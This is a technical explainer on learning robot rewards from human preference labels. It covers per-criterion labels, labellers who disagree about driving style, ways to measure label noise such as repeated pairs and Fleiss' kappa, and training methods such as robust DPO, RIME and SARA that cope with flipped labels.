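|---|---|---|---|
| Set the table | 94% | 77% | 65% |
| Plate the toast | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Fold the shorts | 55% | 30% | 25% |
| Put a cube in the requested bowl | 81% | 19% | 29% |
| Average | 75% | 34% | 37% |

The 38-point gap is relative to imitating the original demonstrations and the robot's own successes, a method that uses no preference labels. The gap to overall preferences is 41 points, with about the same number of labels for both methods on every task except the shorts. The cube task favours separate criteria by design, because the requested bowl changes and one overall score can't represent three different targets. Without the cube task, the gap to overall preferences is still large, at 34 points.

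It is less clear whether the gain comes from the labels or from how the policy uses them. The overall-preference version also gave its policy a target score, but only one, while the full method gave several. In a simulated task of putting two objects into boxes in the right order, the policy succeeded 84% of the time with separate criteria and 79% with overall preferences, a difference well within the margin of error. Another version averaged the separate scores and used the average to weight the attempts its policy imitated, and it succeeded only 18% of the time. Its labels were as detailed as the full method's, so on this task the policy training mattered far more than the detail of the labels.

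In the other simulated task, keeping the criteria separate helped considerably. The robot had to put a nut on the right-hand peg quickly, but the recordings showed fast attempts only for the left-hand peg. The policy given separate scores for speed and peg combined them and took about 253 steps, while the policy given overall preferences took about 392. No experiment collected separate labels, merged them into one score and trained the policy to aim for it. Doing so would show how much of the real-robot gain comes from asking clearer questions.

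Asking separate questions also saves time per label, because the labeller watches the videos once and answers several questions about them. Torne and colleagues measured a speed-up of about 1.85 times. But with five criteria, each pair takes about 2.7 times as long as it would with one question (5 / 1.85), so a team that needs a fixed number of pairs will spend more time labelling.

### When people want different driving

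Separate criteria don't settle what to do when people rank the criteria differently. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer fast driving, 40% prefer gentle driving, and everyone answers without mistakes. Each compares a fast clip with a gentle one. A single reward model fits the labels best when it predicts a 60% chance for the fast clip, which means a difference in reward of

R(fast) − R(gentle) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

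The policy then maximises that reward, so it drives fast every time rather than 60% of the time, although 40% of the labellers voted against fast driving. The reward model would be the same if every labeller slightly preferred fast driving and answered somewhat randomly, because the formula treats a split vote as evidence that the clips are almost equally good. Anyone who treated fast driving as the correct answer would also measure a 40% error rate, even though no labeller made a mistake.

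A compromise may not win either. Suppose labellers rate their favourite style 10, their least favourite 0 and moderate driving 7. Moderate driving has the highest average rating, at 7, compared with 6 for fast and 4 for gentle. But 60% of labellers prefer fast to moderate driving, so fast wins again when the styles are compared in pairs. Each label records only which style the labeller preferred, and these labellers answer so consistently that the labels don't show how strong their preferences are.

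The result also depends on who does the most labelling. If the gentle drivers each judge twice as many pairs as the fast ones, they supply 80 labels for every 60 from the fast drivers, or 57% of the total, so the same population now gets a gentle car.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, propose a small number of policies, one for each group of people with similar tastes. Each user marks a few segments as good or bad, which is simpler than comparing segments. A shared network first learns from everyone's recordings, without labels, how the body moves. The software then alternates between assigning each user to the reward model that best explains their answers and refitting each reward model to its own group. Users from other groups keep a small weight in the refit so that a small group's reward model doesn't overfit.

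Assigning a person to a group takes far fewer labels than training a separate reward model for them. Suppose someone has labelled five clips, and the gentle group's reward model gives each of their answers a probability of 0.8, while the fast group's model gives each 0.4. The probability of all five answers is then about 0.33 under the gentle model and 0.01 under the fast one. If both groups were equally likely to begin with, there is a 97% probability that the person belongs with the gentle drivers.

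In simulated walking and running tasks, Kim and colleagues report that their group policies served the population better than either one shared policy or a separate policy per user, on three measures of overall welfare. The comparison with separate policies suggests that full personalisation can do worse than grouping when each person gives only a few noisy labels. But the users and their noise were modelled, so the result doesn't show that real passengers fall into such clear groups. The developer also chooses the number of groups in advance, so with two groups, someone who wants a third kind of driving still has to use one of the two policies.

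Freeform Preference Learning offers another way to personalise. Because its policy accepts a target score for each criterion, one driving policy could in principle serve both groups, with a higher speed target for one passenger and a higher smoothness target for another. The cube task was a simple version of this, in which the same policy had to use whichever bowl the user asked for, but it did not test users with conflicting wishes.

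People can also state a preference in words instead of making comparisons. In *LIBERO-PeRM*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 312 simulated manipulation tasks. It measures whether a robot completes a task separately from whether it does so the way the user prefers. For example, a robot might put a mug on the table but fail to turn the handle outward. The benchmark's 37 individual preferences cover how the arm moves, how it performs a skill and which objects a particular user would choose.

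The tested policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They struggled to follow stated preferences without extra training. They could learn the preferences from demonstrations, but still had difficulty applying them to new tasks and handling conflicts between them. The benchmark only includes preferences that can be put into words and checked automatically. Many people can recognise a comfortable ride but would struggle to specify one, so comparisons remain useful for them.

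### One standard for safety

The case for personalisation is much weaker when the behaviour puts other people at risk. A passenger who likes to follow the car in front closely is also choosing for the people in that car, and cyclists and pedestrians didn't label any clips. Going with the majority doesn't solve this, because if 95% of labellers prefer the car that passes a cyclist with less room, the reward model will learn to reward leaving less room.

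Researchers already treat some preferences as errors. Knox and colleagues removed the data of anyone who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, reasoning that these people had misunderstood the task or weren't paying attention. They could do this because they had set the rules of the game. A developer needs to set similar rules before labelling starts, or there will be no basis for treating a dangerous preference as an error.

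A shared standard also makes checking easier. Kim and colleagues give the example of powered leg exoskeletons for medical use, which in the United States need software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. Doing that for three policies is much more realistic than for every patient.

A small team of engineers or labellers writing the standard may not represent the people who will live with it. The same limit can also suit some people better than others. A walking speed that is safe for one exoskeleton user might make another fall, so a shared limit on the risk of falling makes more sense than a shared limit on speed.

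The instructions for the driving policy could follow the pattern used for Ant. Labellers would first judge whether the car keeps a safe distance, and would consider speed or smoothness only when two clips are equally safe. They could also give a reason whenever they reject a clip as unsafe, which added less than a second per answer in the racing-car experiment by Kazantzidis and colleagues. Developers could pool all labellers' safety answers and fit separate reward models for style.

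Even then, the instructions don't guarantee a safe policy. The reward model adds up scores, so a large enough reward for speed can outweigh a near miss, especially if near misses are rare in two-second clips. The developer still needs a hard limit on distance and speed outside the learned reward, and a separate collision test for every policy.

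## Measuring how noisy the labels are

Even with good instructions, labellers sometimes miss a hard brake or press the wrong key. The usual measure of such mistakes is the flip rate η, the probability that a recorded label is the reverse of the one the labeller's own criterion would give. Nobody can observe this rate directly, because the criterion is in the labeller's head. Researchers can only compare labels with a substitute for it, such as the same person's second answer, other people's answers, an answer fixed in advance or a reward function. Each comparison misses some errors and counts some labels that match the labeller's criterion as mistakes.

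### Checks a project can run

The cheapest check is to show a person some pairs twice without announcing it. If each answer comes out reversed with probability η, independently of the others, the two answers differ whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

share of changed answers = 2η(1 − η)

Someone who changes 18 of 100 repeated answers has a flip rate of about 10%, since 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. A flip rate of 90% would give the same result, because a person who reversed nearly every answer would be just as consistent. Repeated questions can't detect a mistake that someone makes the same way each time, so a labeller who misread the instructions and always picks the faster car would have a measured flip rate of zero.

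Repeats can also make a labeller look less reliable than they are. Changing an answer about two equally good clips does no harm, and someone who has seen much better driving in the meantime may have raised their standards. Labellers may also remember their first answer and repeat it, which hides errors, so the second showing should come well after the first. Swapping the left and right clips for the second showing exposes labellers who always press "left", because they then pick a different clip. Without the swap, they would look perfectly consistent.

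Giving the same pair to several people shows which labellers differ from the rest and which pairs labellers disagree on. It can't separate mistakes from differences in taste or reveal a mistake that everyone makes, for instance because the camera angle hides a cyclist.

Pairs with a known answer, such as a smooth drive beside a crash, identify people who aren't paying attention or have misunderstood the task. Knox and colleagues used such a test to remove people who preferred hitting a sheep. But these pairs have to be obvious, so the error rate on them understates how often people mislabel closer pairs. If the "known" answer is just the developer's opinion, a careful labeller with different taste will fail the test.

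Comparing labels with a reward function can reveal that a labeller consistently departs from the intended criterion, which labelling the same pairs again would not show. But any fault in the reward function also gets counted as labeller error. In Merk and colleagues' drone study, the labeller had written the reward function, yet their labels contradicted it on 39% of pairs.

For the driving policy, these checks add little work to collecting 1,000 labels. Repeating 100 pairs, giving another 100 to a second person and adding 20 obvious ones makes 220 extra answers, which take about 15 to 26 minutes at 4 to 7 seconds each. The repeated pairs should be a random sample of the training pairs, and 20 would be too few for a precise estimate. If 18% of answers change, the flip rate is between about 6% and 15% with 100 repeats, but between about 1% and 22% with 20.

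### Fleiss' kappa

People who guess will still agree some of the time, so raw agreement between labellers makes them look more reliable than they are. Fleiss' kappa, a statistic from 1971, corrects for this. Suppose n people label a pair of clips, and n₁ of them give the first possible answer, n₂ the second, and so on. The chance that two of these people, picked at random, gave the same answer is

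P = (n₁² + n₂² + … − n) / (n(n − 1))

Averaging P over all the pairs of clips gives the observed agreement. The agreement expected by chance, Pₑ, is the sum of the squared shares of each answer in the whole dataset. Kappa is the part of the possible improvement over chance that the labellers achieved:

κ = (average P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

It is 1 if everyone always agrees and 0 if they agree no more than chance would produce.

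Suppose 50 people judge each pair, and for every pair 30 choose one clip, 10 choose the other, 5 call it a tie and 5 can't tell. P is then 1,000 / 2,450, or 0.41. If the popular clip is the first clip in half the pairs and the second in the rest, the shares of the four answers are 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, so Pₑ is 0.34 and kappa is only 0.10. This would count as poor agreement, even though three times as many people chose the popular clip as the other one. If the split were 41, 5, 2 and 2, kappa would be 0.44, which counts as moderate.

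Kappa isn't a flip rate, because it counts a disagreement between "first is better" and "equally good" as much as one between two opposite answers. It also depends on the clips, so it can rise because the pairs are easier to judge, even if nobody labels more carefully.

### Fifty answers per pair

In their crowd experiment, Metcalf and colleagues taught a simulated two-legged walker to stand, walk and run. For each task, they trained some policies on the crowd's labels, some on synthetic labels, and some directly on the benchmark's hand-written reward. Every policy trained for 500,000 steps. Those that learned from labels received 1,000 labels in ten rounds, the last at step 190,000.

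Each crowd label was the most common answer among 50 people, and the researchers discarded pairs for which that answer was "cannot tell". The synthetic labeller always chose the clip with more reward. The scores below are averages over ten runs, divided by the score of the policy trained on the reward itself. Each cell gives the score for the policy trained on human labels, then the score for the one trained on synthetic labels.

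| | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short test after the first round | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.87 / 0.69 | 1.01 / 0.96 |
| Average up to the last round | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.40 / 0.42 |
| Average after the last round | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.80 / 0.91 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

In the first round, the walker had not yet learned anything about the tasks, so the crowd judged the same 200 pairs of aimless movement for all three tasks. The crowd's labels matched the synthetic ones on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. Some of the mismatches were ties, which only the crowd gave. After 20,000 steps of training on labels from this round alone, the human-trained policies did better than the synthetic-trained ones on every task.

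The two kinds of policy then performed almost equally well until the last round of labels. After that round, the policies trained on synthetic labels did better, especially at standing, where those trained on human labels hardly improved.

Agreement within the crowd rose from a kappa of about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. The first-round figure is an average over pairs that varied widely, and about 30 of the 200 already had a kappa of around 0.5.

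Discarding disputed pairs might seem an easy way to get cleaner labels. To test this, Metcalf and colleagues trained policies on the 100 first-round pairs with the most agreement, the 100 with the least, or 100 chosen at random:

| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

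Random pairs worked better for standing and walking, and the difference for running was within one standard deviation. The comparison between the pairs with the most and least agreement is weaker than it looks, because only 173 pairs were usable and 27 of them appear in both groups. Still, the result doesn't justify collecting several answers per pair just to discard the disputed ones.

### Why agreement and usefulness came apart

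Metcalf and colleagues offer two conflicting explanations. They argue that the human-trained policies fall behind because comparing clips gets harder for people as the walker comes closer to the target behaviour. But they suggest that the rising agreement comes from comparisons getting easier, possibly because more pairs contain one clearly better clip. Both could be true of different pairs, but the experiment didn't test either.

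Random mistakes probably didn't cause the late gap. If 50 people each mislabelled a quarter of the pairs independently, their majority would be wrong on fewer than one pair in 1,000. Whatever made the crowd's labels differ from the synthetic ones must have affected many people in the same way.

The crowd may have shared a criterion that differed from the reward. The standing task fits this explanation best. By the eighth round, labellers agreed strongly on most of its pairs, and on more of them than for walking or running, yet over all of training its labels matched the synthetic ones least. When people agree with each other but not with the reward, they are probably considering something it leaves out or ignoring something it includes.

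The scores can't show which criterion was better, because they come from the same reward that produced the synthetic labels. In the researchers' example of a learned "walk", both the walker's feet leave the ground at once, which makes it a run. They remark that its "walk" and "run" may technically be swapped. The crowd's walking policies still earned 0.80 of the reference return after the last round. The walker may therefore earn a high return without walking, or a low return even if the labels were good.

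Pairs with high agreement also tend to add little information. Almost everyone can tell an upright walker from one lying on its back, and once the reward model can too, more labels of this kind barely change it. The disputed pairs include some that merely confuse labellers, but also close comparisons that the model still has to learn.

Metcalf and colleagues attribute the crowd's early lead to its ties. When the agent flails equally badly in two clips, the hand-written reward still gives one clip a slightly higher total, so the synthetic labeller records a full preference for it. The crowd labels the pair a tie, which more accurately trains the reward model to treat the clips as about equally good.

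The training schedule may also have contributed to the late gap. Policies trained for another 310,000 steps after the last labels, so any behaviour that the reward model overrated could spread uncorrected. The policies trained on synthetic labels had the same schedule, but their reward models were learning the formula used to score the policies.

### Asking the same person twice

The crowd experiment can't measure how often individuals contradict themselves, because the platform didn't let anyone judge the same pair twice. It also hides most of the noise a normal project would face. With the 30–10–5–5 split from the kappa example, a project that collects one answer per pair would get the majority's answer only 60% of the time.

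*RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026), a robotics dataset, uses repeated scenes to check how consistently people label. Ten people looked at 1,800 still scenes and ticked any of five possible robot actions they would like. Twenty of the scenes appeared a second time without being marked as repeats. Each person therefore made 100 yes-or-no decisions twice (20 scenes with five actions each), and the consistency score is the share that stayed the same. The score doesn't count differences between people as errors, which is sensible for a dataset about personal preferences.

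The researchers use the score as a weight, so that consistent people count for more in the overall results. This reduces the influence of inconsistent people only mildly. People ticked 2.24 of the five actions on average, and someone who ticked at random at that rate would still repeat about half of their decisions, and so keep about half the weight of a perfectly consistent person. Subtracting chance agreement first, as kappa does, would fix this. People may also be more consistent about still pictures than about moving clips, where they have to notice things before they can judge them.

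The most worrying recent evidence of inconsistency comes from people rating text rather than movement. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many answers in RLHF datasets aren't stable preferences. Sometimes people have no opinion and answer because the form requires it. Sometimes they make up a preference on the spot, which would have been different if the question had been worded differently. Dropping the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

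These percentages shouldn't be applied to driving clips, because they concern harm, which is a contested idea. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably do have stable preferences when one option is clearly better. Some control tasks offer such clear choices, since most people can recognise a robot lying on its back. Judging which ride is more comfortable is closer to the questions that worry the researchers, especially when the labeller has only seen the ride on a screen.

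Their checks can be used on clips without changes. Repeating a pair in a later session detects answers with no opinion behind them. Asking an equivalent question in different words, such as "which car would you rather sit in?" and "which car would you rather not sit in?", detects preferences that depend on the wording. Changing the order of the options detects people who take the first acceptable one. They point out that none of these checks detects a person who consistently understands a word differently from everyone else. If one labeller takes "smooth" to mean gentle braking and another takes it to mean staying in the lane, both will pass every repeat. Detecting this takes other methods, such as asking people how they understood the word or testing statistically whether different groups of labellers respond differently to the same question. If people do understand the word differently,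 the question needs rewriting.

### When most labels contradict the reward

The highest error rates for control come from a task in which a simulated hand manipulates a pen. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked two sets of human labels from an earlier project against the task's reward function. They found that 60% of the labels in one set and 55% in the other contradicted the reward. The researchers call the labels exceptionally noisy and say this limited how well their policies performed.

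However, an error rate above one half probably has some cause other than carelessness. A labeller who pressed keys at random would be wrong half the time. To be wrong 60% of the time, they would have to know the right answer and usually give the other one. Luck could produce such a rate in a small sample, since 100 coin tosses come up heads 60 or more times about 3% of the time, but with 1,000 labels it practically never would.

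The labellers may have judged how well the hand did rather than the clip's total reward, as Knox and colleagues argue people often do. They would then prefer a clip in which the hand moves a badly placed pen neatly into position over one in which it lets a well-placed pen drift away, even if the second clip has the higher total reward. In that case the labels are fine, and summed reward is a poor measure to check them against.

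The data may also contain a fault. If a program swapped "first" and "second" when storing the labels, a true contradiction rate of 40% would appear as 60%.

Ties could produce the same effect, and Yang and colleagues don't explain how they counted them. If 30% of the labels were ties and each counted as a contradiction, the overall contradiction rate would be 60% even if people agreed with the reward on 57% of the remaining pairs.

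An engineer who finds a figure like this can sort the pairs by their difference in total reward to narrow down the cause. Contradictions caused by close calls should become rare as the difference grows. If contradictions stay common when one clip scores far higher, a different criterion or a storage fault is more likely, and watching a few dozen of those pairs should show which.

The trained policies' scores don't establish whether most of these labels were wrong. Yang and colleagues' own method scored 70.2 and 89.0 with them, which seems high if most were wrong, but a rival method scored only 4.5 and 14.4. All of these policies also learned from fixed recordings, some of which show the pen handled well. Such training can produce a decent policy even from a bad reward, because it keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour. Yang and colleagues chose other tasks for most of their tests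 to avoid this problem. In one of those tasks, with a simulated four-legged robot, they reversed labels at random, and the preference-based methods performed worse as the reversal rate approached 50%.

### Simulated labellers

Because nobody knows the true flip rate of real people, researchers often test their methods on programs that make mistakes at a known rate. The *B-Pref* benchmark made this systematic. Its labellers all start from a known reward and can answer at random according to an extended version of the Bradley-Terry formula:

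P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(R(A) − R(B))))

The constant β sets how reliable the labeller is. With β = 1 this is the ordinary formula. With β = 7, a lead of 1 is enough to make the chance of preferring A 99.9%, while β = 0 gives a coin toss. The benchmark compares six labellers:

- **Oracle** always prefers the clip with the higher total.
- **Stoc** answers at random according to the formula, so most of its errors are on close pairs.
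- **Mistake** reverses the correct answer with a fixed probability, however obvious the pair.
- **Skip** declines to answer when both clips earn too little reward.
- **Equal** gives a tie when the totals are close.
- **Myopic** gives more weight to the end of a clip. If the weight shrinks by a tenth for each step back in time, the first of 20 steps counts only 14% as much as the last.

The researchers tested two training methods on walking robots and simulated robot arms. Wrong answers, from Stoc and Mistake, often hurt performance the most. On the four-legged robot, ties and skipped questions helped more than perfect labels. This fits Metcalf and colleagues' explanation of why their crowd did well early on.

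These labellers are useful for finding out how much of a given error a method can tolerate, but they leave out a good deal about how people label. The benchmark varies one flaw at a time, so no labeller is both short-sighted and careless, although users can combine the flaws. All the labellers share one reward function, so they can't represent people who disagree about, for example, how gentle a ride should be. They read the reward directly, so they can't miss something because of the camera angle. Their mistakes are also independent from one pair to the next, whereas a tired person may get twenty in a row wrong, and many people can make the same mistake.

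These omissions may matter in practice. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compared five ways of fitting a reward model and estimating its uncertainty. For their main tests, Zhou and Biyik generated labels with the formula above, which made roughly 5–15% of them wrong, and their own method learned to predict these labels well from 60 questions. When they switched to real crowd labels for control tasks, none of the five methods fitted the labels well, and choosing informative questions worked no better than choosing at random. They think this is probably because crowd members wanted different things, which their model can't represent. A high flip rate could also cause a poor fit, and repeated pairs would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

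## Training when some labels are wrong

Suppose the checks on the driving labels suggest a flip rate of 20%. The developer can collect more labels, ask several people about each pair, use a training method that allows for mistakes, or use software to find and remove wrong labels. Most of the theory and tests assume that the mistakes are random.

### What random flips do to the reward

Let p be the probability that the labeller's own criterion favours clip A. The recorded label favours A if the labeller chose A and no flip happened, or if the labeller chose B and a flip did happen:

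observed probability = (1 − η)·p + η·(1 − p) = (1 − 2η)·p + η

With p = 0.9 and η = 0.2, the observed probability is 0.74. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model fits this probability, so it learns a reward gap of ln(0.74 / 0.26) = 1.05 between the clips instead of the true gap of ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20.

This would do little harm if every gap shrank in the same proportion, because the software rescales the learned rewards anyway. But large gaps shrink more than small ones:

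| True gap | True chance of preferring A | Observed chance at η = 0.2 | Fitted gap | Share of gap that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 60% | 56% | 0.24 | 59% |
| 2.20 | 90% | 74% | 1.05 | 48% |
| 5.00 | 99.3% | 79.6% | 1.36 | 27% |

One label in five is wrong even when the better clip is obvious, so the fitted gap can't exceed ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39.

The policy then trains on these compressed rewards. Suppose that 80% of the time nothing goes wrong, and a fast clip's reward is 1 higher than a gentle clip's. In the other 20%, the fast car has a near miss, and its clip's reward is 5 lower than the gentle clip's. The average advantage of fast driving is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, so the policy should drive gently. If people compare both kinds of fast clip with gentle ones and 20% of the labels are flipped, the fitted gaps shrink to 0.57 and 1.36. The average advantage of fast driving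 becomes 0.8 × 0.57 − 0.2 × 1.36 = +0.18, and the policy learns to drive fast.

These gaps would remain even with an unlimited number of labels of the same kind. With a limited number, the reward model also overrates some behaviour by chance, and a policy trained for high scores tends to find that behaviour.

### Telling the software about the flips

The simplest fix is to include the flip rate, η, in the prediction. The reward model calculates P, the probability that A is better, but the software compares the labels with (1 − 2η)·P + η. At η = 0.2, a gap of 2.20 now gives a prediction of 74%, which matches the labels, so the model can keep the correct gap. The same formula works when people sometimes answer at random. If 10% of answers are random, the flip rate is 5%, because half of the random answers are right by luck.

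Assuming a flip rate also limits the damage from a single wrong answer. When the model already scores the better clip 3 higher than the other, the ordinary loss pushes towards a wrong answer with a strength of 0.95. Assuming 5% flips reduces this to 0.44, and assuming 20% reduces it to 0.12.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct the loss itself. They developed the method for DPO, but it works for reward models too. If L is the ordinary loss for a label, then

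corrected loss = [ (1 − η)·L(recorded label) − η·L(reversed label) ] / (1 − 2η)

If a model gives A a 73% chance, the ordinary loss is 0.31 for a label of A and 1.31 for a label of B. At η = 0.2, the corrected losses are −0.02 and 1.65. If the labeller prefers A, the recorded label is A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, so the corrected loss averages 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss for the correct label.

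The correction adds η / (1 − 2η), or 0.33, to the strength of every push, including those from wrong labels. A label of A now pushes with 0.60 instead of 0.27, and a label of B with 1.06 instead of 0.73. The average push is still correct because correct labels outnumber wrong ones by four to one. However, the push never falls below 0.33, even for clips whose rewards are already far apart, so a large network that sees only one label per pair could keep lowering its loss by moving the rewards further apart. The proofs assume bounded parameters, which rules this out. Someone using the loss would need to limit the rewards or stop training early.

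Both remedies depend on the assumed flip rate, and guessing too high is worse than guessing too low. Suppose the labels favour A 74% of the time and the true flip rate is 20%. A developer who assumes 10% gets P = 0.8 and a gap of 1.39, which is a partial correction. A developer who assumes 30% would need P = 1.1 to explain the labels, which is impossible, so training widens the gap as far as it can. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest trying several rates and keeping the one that works best on labels held back from training.

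Label smoothing is an older technique that looks similar. It replaces the weights of 1 and 0 in each label with, for example, 0.8 and 0.2, so training stops widening the gap between two clips once the model gives the recorded winner an 80% chance. This discourages the network from memorising individual labels, but it also shrinks gaps that flipped labels have already shrunk. In the first example, flips reduce a gap of 2.20 to 1.05, and smoothing at the same rate reduces it further to 0.59.

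Chowdhury and colleagues compared these losses on text. They flipped 40% of 10,000 preference labels for a language model that completes film reviews, and a sentiment program scored how positive the results were. Each score is the average at the end of training:

| | DPO | Reward model, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, ordinary loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% flipped, ordinary loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
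| 40% flipped, label smoothing | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% flipped, corrected loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The corrected loss did best both times, while smoothing helped once and hurt once. The test suited the correction, because the flips were random and the researchers had removed pairs with nearly equal scores. They ran no control tasks.

### How many more labels

Correcting the loss removes the bias, but flipped labels still carry less information. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error in the learned policy's parameters is at most proportional to

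(1 / (1 − 2η)) · √(d / n)

where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of labels. To keep the error the same as η rises, n has to grow by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2η)². The square arises because flips reduce the average signal in each label to 1 − 2η of its former size, while averaging n labels reduces the randomness only by √n.

The table applies this factor to a task that needs 1,000 labels when none are wrong:

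| Flip rate | Multiplier | Labels | Time at 4 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1,000 | 1 h 7 min |
| 10% | 1.6 | 1,563 | 1 h 44 min |
| 20% | 2.8 | 2,778 | 3 h 5 min |
| 30% | 6.25 | 6,250 | 6 h 57 min |
| 40% | 25 | 25,000 | 27 h 47 min |

Reducing the flip rate from 30% to 20%, perhaps with clearer instructions or a better camera angle, would save nearly four hours, compared with 37 minutes for reducing it from 10% to 0%.

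The multiplier applies to label counts from error-free synthetic labellers. The plan of 500 to 1,000 labels for the driving policy came mostly from studies with human labellers, so it already allows for some mistakes, and applying the multiplier would count them twice. The multiplier also depends on how precisely the flip rate is known. If the measured rate is 10% but the true rate could be anywhere from 6% to 15%, the multiplier could be anywhere from 1.3 to 2.0.

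The guarantee holds strictly only if the policy's log-probabilities are weighted sums of fixed features and the recorded behaviour varies in all of those features. For a neural network, the bound has an extra term that doesn't disappear however many labels there are. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing flip rates than for predicting how many labels a particular controller needs.

### Three answers or three pairs

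Asking three people about every pair and keeping the majority answer also reduces errors. If each person is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong when two or all three of them are wrong:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

At an error rate of 10.4%, the multiplier is 1.59. But each pair now needs three answers, so voting takes 4.8 times the error-free count, compared with 2.8 times for one answer per pair. For the 1,000-label task, that is about 4,780 answers with voting and 2,778 without.

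Asking a third person only when the first two disagree, which happens for 32% of pairs, gives the same error rate as always asking three. It needs 2.32 answers per pair, for a total of 3.7 times the number needed if labels had no errors. That is still more than labelling new pairs once each would need.

In the example, the result reverses and voting becomes more efficient once producing a new pair takes more than about 1.7 times as much effort as one answer, equivalent to roughly 7 seconds of labelling time. In a simulator, the policy produces clips during training anyway, so an extra pair takes almost no extra effort. On a real robot, an attempt can take a minute, and someone has to reset the table afterwards. But 50 recorded attempts can be combined into 1,225 different pairs, although pairs that share an attempt add less new information than pairs made from new attempts.

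Collecting several answers per pair can also make sense if the training method fails above a certain error rate, or if the developer needs to find careless labellers. Training on all the answers is usually better than training on the majority answer alone, because a 3–0 vote is stronger evidence than a 2–1 vote.

### Removing suspect labels

Another approach is to look for the wrong labels. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns first and memorise exceptions later, so a label that still contradicts the model after some training is more likely to be wrong. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, turned this idea into a filter for control tasks. RIME works in five steps:

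1. Before any labelling, the policy explores on its own, with a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The reward model learns to predict this exploration reward, so it doesn't start from random values.
2. Once labels arrive, the software scores how surprising each one is. For a label without a tie, the score is −ln(the probability the model gave to the recorded answer), which is 0.69 at 50% and 3.0 at 5%.
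3. Labels below a lower threshold go into training as they are. The threshold is −ln ρ + 0.5ρ + β·s, where ρ is the largest loss among the labels trusted in the previous update, s is the spread of the scores, and β falls from 3 to 1 during training.
4. Labels with a score above 6.9, to which the model gave less than a 0.1% chance, go into training with the answer reversed.
5. The update leaves out everything in between.

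For example, if ρ is 0.2 and s is 0.5, the filter at first rejects labels to which the model gives less than a 4% chance. Once β has fallen to 1, it rejects those below 11%. The threshold starts low because the model can give a correct label a low probability when the behaviour is new.

Cheng and colleagues tested RIME on six simulated tasks against PEBBLE, a widely used method with no special protection against wrong labels. With 30% of synthetic labels flipped at random, the averages over five runs were:

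| | Walking robot (score) | Four-legged robot (score) | Pressing a button (success) | Hammering (success) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| PEBBLE with label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| PEBBLE without the most surprising labels | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

Smoothing made little difference. The third method drops a growing share of the labels with the largest loss, up to 30%. It achieved most of RIME's gain on two of the four tasks, but the 30% limit equalled the true flip rate, which would be unknown in a real project. The results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 42 percentage points for RIME on the hammering task.

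The same researchers varied the number of labels, which gives a rough check on the multipliers. In theory, going from 10% to 20% wrong labels should take 1.8 times as many labels, and going from 10% to 30% should take four times as many. They only tried doubling:

| Task | 10% wrong | 20% wrong, twice the labels | 30% wrong, twice the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot | 909 | 894 | 741 |
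| Four-legged robot | 484 | 477 | 301 |
| Pressing a button | 99.9% | 93.4% | 80.0% |

Doubling nearly made up for the extra errors at 20% but fell well short at 30%, as the formula predicts. Five runs per result are too few to confirm the exact factor, but the agreement is encouraging because the formula was derived for much simpler policies.

RIME also worked with human labels. Five students with no robotics background gave 100 labels while a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips. They received no guidance beyond the goal, and nearly 40% of their labels contradicted an expert's hand-written reward. RIME still produced consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

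The random-flip formula can't easily explain this success. At a flip rate of 40%, 100 labels carry about as much information as four correct ones, which is probably too few to teach a robot a backflip. The students' flips probably weren't random. Either they made most of their "errors" on close pairs, where a wrong answer does little harm, or they judged by a sensible criterion that differed from the expert's reward.

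### Learning without fitting every label

Some newer methods avoid deciding which labels are wrong. SARA, the method in *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025), ignores which clips were compared with each other and puts all the winning clips into one set and all the losing clips into another. One network turns each clip into a list of numbers, and a second network summarises a group of clips. Each round of training randomly splits both sets in half, then adjusts the networks so that the summaries of the two winning halves resemble each other and differ from the summaries of the losing halves. After training, the reward for any behaviour is its similarity to the summary of all the winning clips.

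A bad clip put in the winning set by mistake has little in common with the other winners, so it barely affects the summary. But SARA also loses correct information, because a mediocre clip that beat a terrible one counts as a winner, just like an excellent clip.

Rajaram and colleagues started with 100 to 500 pairs per task, labelled by people or scripts, flipped some of the labels at random, and trained policies from fixed recordings. They compared SARA with Preference Transformer, which fits pairs in the usual Bradley-Terry way. Averaged over the six datasets in their main comparison, the scores were:

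| Labels flipped | Preference Transformer | The same, without the most surprising labels | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77 | 75 | 78 |
| 10% | 77 | 74 | 78 |
| 20% | 67 | 71 | 78 |
| 40% | 61 | 64 | 71 |

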